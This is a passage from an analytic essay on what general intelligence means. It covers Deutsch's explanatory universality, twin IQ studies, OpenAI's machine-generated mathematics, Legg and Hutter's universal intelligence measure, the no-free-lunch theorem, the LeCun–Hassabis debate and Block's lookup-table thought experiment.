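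Deutsch's argument depends on additions to memory that become part of the person, so that she is the one who understands. If a woman had a box in the next room that printed correct answers about the aliens' physics, we wouldn't say that she understood it. But suppose that extra memory became part of her brain over many years, and that she used it as naturally as the memory she was born with. She would then be more like a child who grows up to be a physicist, who couldn't have followed any of the physics at five but now understands it herself. Additions of this kind are much harder to make than the box.

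### Ideas that might be closed to us

Apes can't understand quantum mechanics and don't know that it exists. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that we may be in the same position. As Deutsch described this view to Patel, aliens might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we could never understand, whatever hardware we added to our brains.

The philosopher Colin McGinn called this situation "cognitive closure" in a 1989 paper. A mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. McGinn argued that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain must produce our experiences, but that we have no way to form a concept of it. Through introspection we can observe our experiences, but not what in the brain produces them. If we examine a brain instead, we find only cells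 and chemicals, and McGinn thought that reasoning from these would only give us more concepts of the same physical kind. A different sort of mind might find the missing concept easy to grasp.

Patel asked Deutsch whether he had a strong reason to think that people who call such questions insoluble are wrong. Deutsch admitted that he couldn't prove them wrong and that no experiment could settle the matter. He objected that each supposed limit is a bad explanation. Someone could claim, with just as much support, that a robot had replaced Patel a minute ago and would recite a prepared script for the next few minutes. If someone says something is impossible, we are entitled to ask why. Mathematicians can answer that question about undecidable propositions because they have proofs, but Rees has nothing comparable.

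This seems a good answer to Rees, who names no particular idea that we can't have and no mechanism that would stop us having it. It is less effective against McGinn, who does propose such a mechanism. To answer him, Deutsch would have to show that McGinn is wrong about where concepts come from. Deutsch has a plausible case. Einstein guessed that space is curved, rather than getting the idea by observing falling objects more closely, and then he and others criticised the guess. If people can guess at things quite unlike anything they have perceived, McGinn's two routes to concepts are not the only ones, though nobody has yet guessed a good explanation of consciousness.

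The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that an ape can't understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them. People, by contrast, understand the question of how brains produce experience well enough to argue about it, which is some reason to hope that we can answer it. But there could still be questions that we can't even ask, and we would have no way of noticing them.

Even if nobody can explain why human understanding should have a limit, it may still have one, so Deutsch also needs a positive reason to think it has none. *The Beginning of Infinity* offers one by comparing minds to writing systems. A scribe who uses a different sign for every word can write only the words that have signs. Once people invented letters to stand for sounds, they could write any word in their language, including words not yet coined. Deutsch believes that our ancestors' minds made a similar jump,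 from a limited set of abilities to an unlimited one. We know why the jump works for letters, because every spoken word is made from a small set of sounds. But nobody has a list of the parts from which people make explanations, so the comparison makes explanatory universality plausible without showing that it is true.

Patel then gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another cat do this. He thought this looked like a guess followed by a test. If a cat can be creative within limits, he suggested, perhaps people are too, with wider limits. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for moving around unfamiliar places, and that jumping on a handle is much like jumping on a branch. He added that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no notion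 of making things briefly worse to get out. He thinks telling a story round a campfire takes far less sophisticated programming, yet no animal can do it. Both accounts of the cat are reasonable, and both men would expect the same behaviour from it.

### Why most people never explain quantum computing

If nearly everyone can explain anything, we might wonder why so few people do. Patel cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, which by his figures put 21% to 24% of Americans at the lowest level. He said people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing.

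Deutsch said yes, if they wanted to learn what they needed to know. He accepted that brain damage can put some things out of a person's reach, but said that if 24% of the population were affected, the cause was definitely not hardware. In his view, these people in effect belong to a different culture. To study quantum computing, a newcomer who already knew physics and logic would only have to learn English, but someone who thought mainly in terms of pride and fear would have to learn much more.

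Patel found it mysterious that people would choose to do badly on tests and take lower-paid jobs. It seemed simpler to him to suppose that they had less mental ability. Deutsch answered that our institutions suit the abilities that educated people already have. A company with 5,000 doors could label each in a different language, but it uses a language that most of its staff can read. A person who can't read the signs will do badly there, whatever their brain is like.

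The survey is weak evidence about what anyone could learn. The US government's 1993 report put the share in the lowest level at 21% to 23%, and many of these people could total an entry on a deposit slip. A quarter of them were immigrants who may still have been learning English, and a third were 65 or older. But Deutsch has no good reason to rule out hardware as the cause just because so many people are affected. Short sight is a hardware problem, and in many countries it affects more than a quarter of adults.

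Patel's other evidence came from identical twins who grew up in different families. He put the correlation between their IQ scores at 0.8, about what we would expect from one person taking the test on two different days. (A 1990 Minnesota study found a figure closer to 0.7 on its main test.) If families and their cultures explained most of the differences in IQ, we would expect separated twins to be less alike. He also mentioned that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3.

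Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that researchers can control for only a few things. He suggested that IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share. Patel thought it strange that parents in different families would all react to a trait that no researcher had identified.

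Patel has the stronger argument. Deutsch's suggestion is a bad explanation by his own standard, because he could change the age or the trait and it would fit the facts just as well. The studies do leave other explanations open, which may be all he meant to show, but that gives us no reason to prefer one of them. The evidence from twins also makes it hard to believe that differences in test scores come only from the culture of the family.

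The correlation between twins' scores may not show that anyone has a fixed limit. It measures whether people who score above average tend to have twins who do too. If better schools raised everyone's score by 15 points, the correlation would stay the same, though everyone would be able to do more than before. Genes can also have a large effect that people then learn to prevent. Children who inherit phenylketonuria used to suffer severe brain damage, but most now avoid it with a special diet. Deutsch similarly told Patel that a person's mental software may be partly genetic and still be open to change.

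The twin studies suggest that people differ, partly for inborn reasons, in how easily they learn what our schools and tests reward. They don't identify any idea that a healthy person couldn't understand after enough years of trying, but Deutsch hasn't shown that no such idea exists. We could test his claim by teaching quantum computing to people who find reading hard, but if some of them failed, he could say that they hadn't really wanted to learn it. He thinks that prehistoric people had our full mental potential for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If a capacity can go unused for that long, we can't easily tell who has it from what they do.

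### How a machine might show that it explains things

A person who can create explanations may never do so, while a machine may give many correct answers without explaining anything. Deutsch argued in 2019 that no test could settle whether a machine can think. A test by conversation needs a judge who can already think, and he saw no reason to believe that a program is closer to being a person if it fools the judge for longer. He also thinks that a real thinker must be able to disobey, and he illustrates the difficulty of testing for this by imagining a school that tries to teach disobedience and gives extra credit to pupils who skip the test.

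The Aeon essay contains a more practical version of this argument. Suppose a programmer wants a program to produce new explanations of dark matter, and lists the explanations she would accept. If the program then printed one of them, it would not be new, because she must have thought of it herself to list it. But she could check an answer without having thought of it first. A physicist can compare a stranger's theory with the evidence, just as anyone can check that 83 times 97 is 8051 without knowing how to factor 8051. Still, no program can do all of her checking for her, because a theory can match every measurement and be as arbitrary as the story of Demeter.

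On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put a test of this kind to Deutsch at an event in Berlin. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that he asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The Windows Central reporter objected that such a model might be poor at many other things. The objection is fair if AGI means breadth, but Deutsch cares about whether the model can create explanations at all.

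Deutsch may care as much about the story of how a model solved a physics problem as about the solution. In a comment in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, not turning prompts into output. But a language model, like a person, can write a convincing story about how it solved a problem whether or not the story is true. To believe it, we would want records made during the work that showed which problems the model considered, what it tried and why it gave up on the ideas that failed.

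### Seven hundred manuscripts

Nobody has reported a machine-made theory of quantum gravity, but mathematics now offers a partial test. An early claim was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claims full solutions for 63% of these groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced something worth publishing on roughly one in eleven.

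Many of these results are still unchecked. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and corrected fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

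A proof in Lean also has to prove the right statement. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, shows the risk. OpenAI had published it in September, and Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one.

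Even a perfect check would establish only that a result was true, not whether its proof would help anyone see why. For example, adding the odd numbers in order gives totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16, which are all squares. A short calculation proves that this always happens. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². Lean could check this calculation, but a reader could accept it and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. She will see the connection if she puts down one coin, adds three around two of its sides to make a two-by-two square, and then adds five more to make a three-by-three square.

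Human readers have had trouble understanding the proofs in some of OpenAI's papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. An even longer proof followed on another famous question, whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the million or so lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, but they said of the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language that "we do not claim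 to fully understand" it.

This doesn't show that the proofs explain nothing, since people also write papers that are almost impossible to read. Before computers checked the classification of finite simple groups, mathematicians had spent many years and tens of thousands of pages on it, and Quanta Magazine says that no human had fully understood it. Better evidence that a machine's proof explains something would be other people using an idea from it elsewhere. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that this has already happened with a proof its model found in May 2026, which disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. If mathematicians with no connection to the company can say what they learned from that proof, that will be stronger evidence than many more proofs checked in Lean.

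The release also bears on Deutsch's demand that a thinker choose its own problems. Some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had come up with them itself. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model may have listed thousands of questions because someone told it to, which is different from being puzzled by one and deciding to spend time on it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the release included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results.

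Some of the missing evidence would be easy to provide. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. A mathematician could then look for failures close to its successes. If the model had proved a theorem but failed on a slightly different question that needed the same idea, we would have some reason to doubt that it understood the idea. The mathematician could also change one assumption in a theorem and ask the model which step of its proof no longer worked and what might replace it, as a teacher does with a pupil who may have learned the proof by heart.

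## Breadth as success in many environments, and whether humans have it

It is often hard to tell whether someone understands a proof, but usually easier to tell whether she can do what we ask. Some researchers therefore define intelligence solely as success across many different situations. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. They also turned this definition into a formula, which required several choices that the wording leaves open.

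### A score that covers every environment

Legg and Hutter first needed a way to give any agent a goal, including agents that don't understand language. A dog trainer does this with treats. They use a reward, a number that the environment sends back after each action, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and change her guess.

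The total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so an environment that goes on forever must give less and less reward as time passes. An agent that learns slowly may therefore miss most of the reward it could have received. This fits Legg and Hutter's view of intelligence, in which solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and solving it after a very long time may take nothing more than trying every possibility.

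Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a principle called Occam's razor. For example, if someone asks us to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 next. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, although the first four numbers don't rule it out.

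To measure simplicity, they take the length of the shortest program that produces the environment on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short program can print it. For most random strings of that length, no program is much shorter than the string itself. Each extra binary digit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight. The agent's intelligence is then

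Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. K(μ) is the number of binary digits in the shortest program for μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, meaning the average total it would earn over many fresh starts. Σ means adding up the weighted rewards for all the environments, and the sum, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's score.

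Suppose there were only three environments, with much shorter programs than real ones would have.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.244. The specialist plays chess perfectly but scores 1 × 1/32, or about 0.031, so the generalist's score is nearly eight times as high.

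Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to do badly for the same reason. They compare it with a very simple program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This program would play chess very badly, but it would learn simple regularities in many other environments, which Deep Blue would not. They add that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas engineers would have to rework Deep Blue.

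Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, looked for a version that a computer could use as a practical test. Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It seems possible to prefer simple explanations for convenience without believing that the world is likely to be simple.

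### Changing the reference machine

Now suppose an engineer designs a computer with chess built in. Starting a game of chess on it takes only two binary digits, while the guessing game takes five and the maze still takes three. The generalist's total stays at 0.244, because it scores 0.6 in every environment and the weights have only changed places. The specialist now scores 1 × 1/4, or 0.250, and beats the generalist, although neither agent plays any differently.

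Legg and Hutter addressed this kind of worry from the start. They describe K as "nearly independent" of the reference machine, because any universal computer can imitate any other once it has a suitable translation program. If the translation program has ten digits, changing machines adds at most ten digits to any K. They expect the translation program to be short for any reasonable machine.

This reply works well for measuring the complexity of something long, since ten digits hardly matter in a million. It works less well for the intelligence score, because ten digits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the environments with the shortest programs have the most weight. In the chess example, no program's length changed by more than three digits.

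Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the scores can change almost completely with the choice of reference machine. They considered AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI weighs every environment that fits what it has seen, favours the simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but on its own reference machine it gets the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter described an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

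They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, will get almost the highest possible score on some reference machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, and a defender could say that nobody would choose them, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily different machines can imitate one another, but his method turned out to give no answer. We could instead require a short translation between our machine and some ordinary one, but then we would have to decide which machine is ordinary.

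Requiring short translations wouldn't exclude every bad machine either. Leike and Hutter describe machines that make AIXI follow a fixed routine for as long as it expects more than some small reward from doing so. If that small reward is a thousandth of the maximum, such a machine needs only about ten extra digits to run the ordinary machine's programs. A translation in the other direction has to describe the routine, but a routine like "do nothing" takes little describing. The problem is still open, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad choice of machine can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

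These results don't make every comparison arbitrary. Programmers have competed to write the smallest chess program, and the winners still take up hundreds of bytes, or thousands of binary digits. So in any ordinary programming language, chess would have a tiny weight, and Deep Blue would get almost no credit for playing it well. We would need a machine with chess already built in to get a different answer.

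But the same is true of nearly everything people care about. A program that simulated a real kitchen would be enormously long, so being able to cook dinner there would add almost nothing to a score. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the similar example of a car driven by AIXI, which nobody would want to ride in because AIXI starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system starts out knowing a lot about them, but would do worse than AIXI at things unrelated to driving. Success across all possible environments is therefore quite different from success across the ones we are likely to meet.

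### Why no agent can succeed everywhere

The "no free lunch" theorem, a version of which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, limits how broad any agent can be. Suppose there are three lamps, each either red or green, and we have to predict the color of the third after seeing the first two. The table shows how two simple rules would do across the eight possible arrangements.

| Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 | "Same as lamp 2" | "Always red" |
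|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | red | right | right |
| red | red | green | wrong | wrong |
| red | green | red | wrong | right |
| red | green | green | right | wrong |
| green | red | red | right | right |
| green | red | green | wrong | wrong |
| green | green | red | wrong | right |
| green | green | green | right | wrong |

Every rule is right in four of the eight arrangements. Whatever the first two lamps show, two arrangements remain, one with a red third lamp and one with a green, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The theorem extends this to larger problems. If we give every possible problem the same weight, no method does better on average than any other on cases it hasn't seen.

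Switching between rules doesn't seem to get around the theorem. A program that chooses between rules still has to output red or green, so it is just a more complicated rule and also gets four out of eight. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests that the theorem wouldn't apply to an AI that could choose from many algorithms, but this seems to be a mistake for the same reason.

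The theorem depends on giving all eight arrangements equal weight. Suppose the lamps often share a switch, so that all red and all green each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six arrangements have 1/12 each. "Same as lamp 2" is now right two thirds of the time, "always red" half the time, and "the opposite of lamp 2" a third of the time. François Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, argues that the laws of physics make some problems far more likely than others, so equal weights don't describe our universe.

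A few good assumptions can therefore help with a wide range of tasks. We expect neighbouring points in a picture to have similar colours, and we expect a chair to stay where we left it. Yampolskiy also quotes work by the physicist Max Tegmark and others, who argue that physics favours simple patterns of the sort that artificial neural networks learn well. An agent that learned such patterns well could succeed at cooking, carpentry and chemistry without solving every problem a mathematician could define.

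### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Whether humans have this kind of breadth became a public argument in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is very specialised. He said we are bad at chess, for example, because we don't have enough memory to search through all the possible moves. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he adds that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us.

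Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning to solve. But he thinks a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the brain is approximately such a system.

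Taken literally, Hassabis's claim is too strong, because no program can learn everything computable. For any program that predicts a lamp's colour, we could build a two-colour lamp that contains a copy of the program, runs it before each flash, and then shows the other colour. The lamp's behaviour is computable, but the program will never predict it correctly, even with unlimited time and data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against the idea of a perfect method for learning from experience.

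Hassabis may have meant only that for each computable task, some training or instruction would enable a person to do it. This weaker claim is much more plausible, since it is true even of the clerk who ran the aliens' program, but it falls short of Deutsch's explanatory universality.

LeCun's example of the chess gadget shows only that people aren't the best possible players of one game, not that they lack breadth. A decathlete would lose the 100 metres to a good sprinter and still be the broader athlete. Hassabis answers that it is amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His answer concerns how many things people can do, which seems more relevant to breadth than how well they do each one.

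We still need some standard of success for each task, and the two men use different ones. LeCun and three colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, so it is hard to say how far he is from it. Draughts is easier to judge because computers have worked out how to play it perfectly, and perfect play by both sides ends in a draw (Togelius 2012, *Human intelligence is overrated*). Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor, lost only a handful of games in more than forty years of competition, so it would be strange to say that he was good at draughts only by human standards.

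Togelius, who studies AI and games, also doubts that individual people have very broad abilities. A chess program can't land a plane, but an ordinary person placed in a cockpit, in a restaurant kitchen or on a horse in Siberia would probably know what to do in at most one of these places. She could learn, but if we count what she could learn as well as what she can do now, a fair comparison would also give the machine time to learn.

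### How many things an eye could be asked to see

LeCun has a more mathematical argument that people are specialised. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He supposes for simplicity that each fibre is either on or off, which gives 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A visual task, such as deciding whether there is a cat in view, assigns a yes or no to every pattern, so the number of possible tasks is 2^(2^1,000,000).

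LeCun compares this with what the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, could store. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses and each takes 32 bits to describe, describing them all takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. The synapses could then be arranged in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) ways, so a brain could be capable of at most that many tasks. Specifying one task among all the possible ones would take 2^1,000,000 bits, one for each pattern, so the brain can manage only an extremely small fraction of the possible tasks.

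The arithmetic is correct, and better estimates would hardly change the result. Even an eye with only 52 fibres would allow more tasks than the brain's synapses have arrangements. Doubling the number of synapses would give enough arrangements for 52 fibres but not for 53.

But the argument shows too much, because it applies to any machine anyone could build. Even a computer that stored one digit on each of the estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe couldn't cover all the tasks for an eye with 266 fibres. By this standard nothing is general, and a person is specialised in the same sense as a thermostat. Most of the tasks counted are also long lists of yes and no with no pattern, unlike recognising a cat, so nobody could learn one except by memorising it. Being unable to memorise such a long list isn't much of a blind spot, so it gives little support to the claim in *AI Must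 Embrace Specialization* that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

### Tasks that people learn badly

A better way to show that people are specialised is to find tasks with a clear pattern that people still learn badly. Yampolskiy quotes an example that LeCun suggested in 2019. Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that mixes up its million fibres, always in the same way. The brain would still receive all the information from the eye, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

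He is probably right, though nobody has tried it. In 2000 the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and two colleagues reported an experiment in which they connected the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets learned to use it to respond to lights. This suggests that brain tissue is more flexible than we might expect, but the fibres kept some of their usual order, and a random mixture would be much harder.

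A computer could make progress on the mixed-up nerve by noting which fibres tend to switch on together, since these probably came from neighbouring points in the eye. Engineers could then use the results to build a second device that put the signals back in order. People would then have solved the problem, even if the child's brain never did. So whether humans have this kind of breadth depends partly on whether we mean a brain by itself or people with their tools and colleagues.

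Another example is the travelling salesman problem. People are quite good at drawing a short route through all the cities on a map. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet says that people do much worse when researchers ask for the longest route instead, worse even than the crude rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited city. The map is the same and the instructions are just as clear, so this is good evidence that human skill at the usual problem is specialised.

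Yampolskiy has a stricter test. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn everything that any other agent can learn, and he argues that people fail. Computers can estimate from a photograph of the back of someone's eye whether the person smokes, and he thinks nobody could learn to do that unaided. He may be right, but his test is so demanding that an animal that could learn thousands of things would fail if any other animal could learn one thing that it couldn't. Breadth seems to be a matter of degree, and Chollet similarly describes general intelligence as a spectrum.

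### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun developed his case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. The four want researchers to stop aiming at AGI. They say that a good goal for the field should be achievable, consistent and come with a way to measure progress, and that the usual definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. In their view, definitions that refer to human abilities contradict themselves because they treat those abilities as general when they aren't. They think OpenAI's definition, which requires machines to outperform people at most economically valuable work, is impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

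Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as impossible to achieve, because no finite system could be good at everything computable. This seems unfair, because Legg and Hutter proposed a scale on which every agent gets some score, and an agent doesn't have to do well everywhere to get a useful one. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the definition values ability over adaptability. But an agent that adapts quickly gets a higher score, because the rewards in a long-running environment have to shrink over time, which leaves less for an agent that learns slowly.

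One of their arguments against generality is that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. This would be a serious problem if every task needed its own share, but a child who learns long division can then divide any number by any other without practising each pair separately. How much a broad system has to give up depends on how much its tasks have in common.

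Instead of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It wouldn't need these skills from the start. Their measure, the speed of adapting to new tasks, is close to Chollet's, though they object to his use of the word "general".

They admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful, and say that economic value or agreement in society might decide it. They treat this as a side issue, but their measure depends on it. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in two days and welding in ten, while another learns bookkeeping in six days and welding in five. If both tasks count equally, the second system is faster, with an average of 5.5 days against 6. If bookkeeping counts twice as much, the first is faster, with about 4.7 days against 5.7. This measure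 needs a choice of weights, as Legg and Hutter's does, and in both cases the choice can change which system ranks higher.

Their goal is also extremely broad. Most people would call a machine general if it could learn to beat humans at surgery, plumbing, poetry and everything else humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing only about semantics, and reply that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal. They have a point, because researchers who equate intelligence with human abilities may neglect useful things that no human can do, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. But a lab could avoid that mistake and still use the word "general".

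They also answer Hassabis and Musk directly. Universal intelligence means success in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means being able to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say humans can do neither. They doubt that brains are anything like Turing machines, and say that even if brains were, people with limited time, memory and attention could handle only a tiny part of what is possible. But Hassabis's claim was about what is possible in theory, so limits of time and memory don't refute it.

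Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which first appeared in Forbes, recommends the proposal in its title. The article says Wyder had contacted the hosts of a show about the paper.

### Disagreements that new words wouldn't settle

LeCun accepts that the disagreement is partly about words, calling it "a question of vocabulary" in his conversation with Manyika. He says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. If everyone said "human-level AI" instead of AGI, he would lose his main objection to the term, and Hassabis could keep building the same systems. Legg already uses different terms for the two ideas. He called his measure universal intelligence, but he uses "minimal AGI" for agents that can handle many human mental tasks, which he said in December 2025 could arrive as early as 2028.

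LeCun and Hassabis also disagree less about present systems than their exchange suggests. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January that the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it. They differ more about how soon it might come, and agreeing on a name for it wouldn't settle that. On the podcast, LeCun called people who predict AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". The Decoder reports that Hassabis said at a Google event in 2026 that AGI was possible within five years.

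It also wouldn't settle whether one broad system can match a collection of specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the same AI shouldn't fold both our proteins and our laundry. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs did, partly because its designers built it only for that. LeCun told Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are all specialised, though some researchers hope to build more general ones. Training a system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them if the tasks compete for the same resources.

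Breadth can also make a system better if its tasks have enough in common, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Some large models already send each question to a small part of the network that specialises in it. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as evidence that specialisation wins, but one could equally call the whole network general, just as we call a hospital general because it has a heart surgeon and an eye surgeon. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, says that the models are strongest at code and mathematics and that their reasoning keeps getting more general. To test whether breadth helps, researchers could give the same amount of computation to one broad model and to several narrow ones, and compare how well they do on tasks from each narrow model's field. They would also need to include tasks that none of the models had trained for, since the narrow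 models may be unable to do them.

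## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Testing a system on tasks it hasn't trained for matters because a system can pass any fixed list of tasks using stored answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour on any subject. Its programmers would list every conversation two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one person's replies made sense. When a judge typed a sentence, the machine would find the stored conversations that began with it, pick one at random and print the next line. After the judge replied, it would look for conversations that began with those three sentences, and so on. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

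Nobody could build this machine. If the judge spoke thirty times and chose from only a thousand sentences each time, the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁹⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the list of conversations is still finite, which is all Block's argument requires.

The machine always replies sensibly, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It is broader than a calculator, since the judge can ask for a pun, a recipe and an opinion on Hamlet and get all three. We could also imagine it answering instantly. So if Block is right, the machine lacks something other than breadth or speed.

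### What the stored answers leave out

Block attributes all the intelligence to the programmers. If the machine prints a clever pun, one of them must have thought of it for that conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own skill.

But the credit for a machine's work doesn't always go to the people who built it. Block accepts that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own although our parents produced us. He thinks the machine he imagined doesn't process information richly enough to count as intelligent, though he wishes he could say more about what this richness is.

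Learning is a good candidate for what separates intelligence from a stored list of replies. Suppose a machine gets through an hour-long typed conversation by looking up each reply in a list its programmers wrote in advance. The judge spends ten minutes explaining a card game she has just invented, and then plays a few hands. The machine plays well because the programmers foresaw the game and every hand. It appears to have learned the game, but only its place in the list has changed. A person who had learned the game could play it again the next day, while the machine would have nothing to print after the hour was up.

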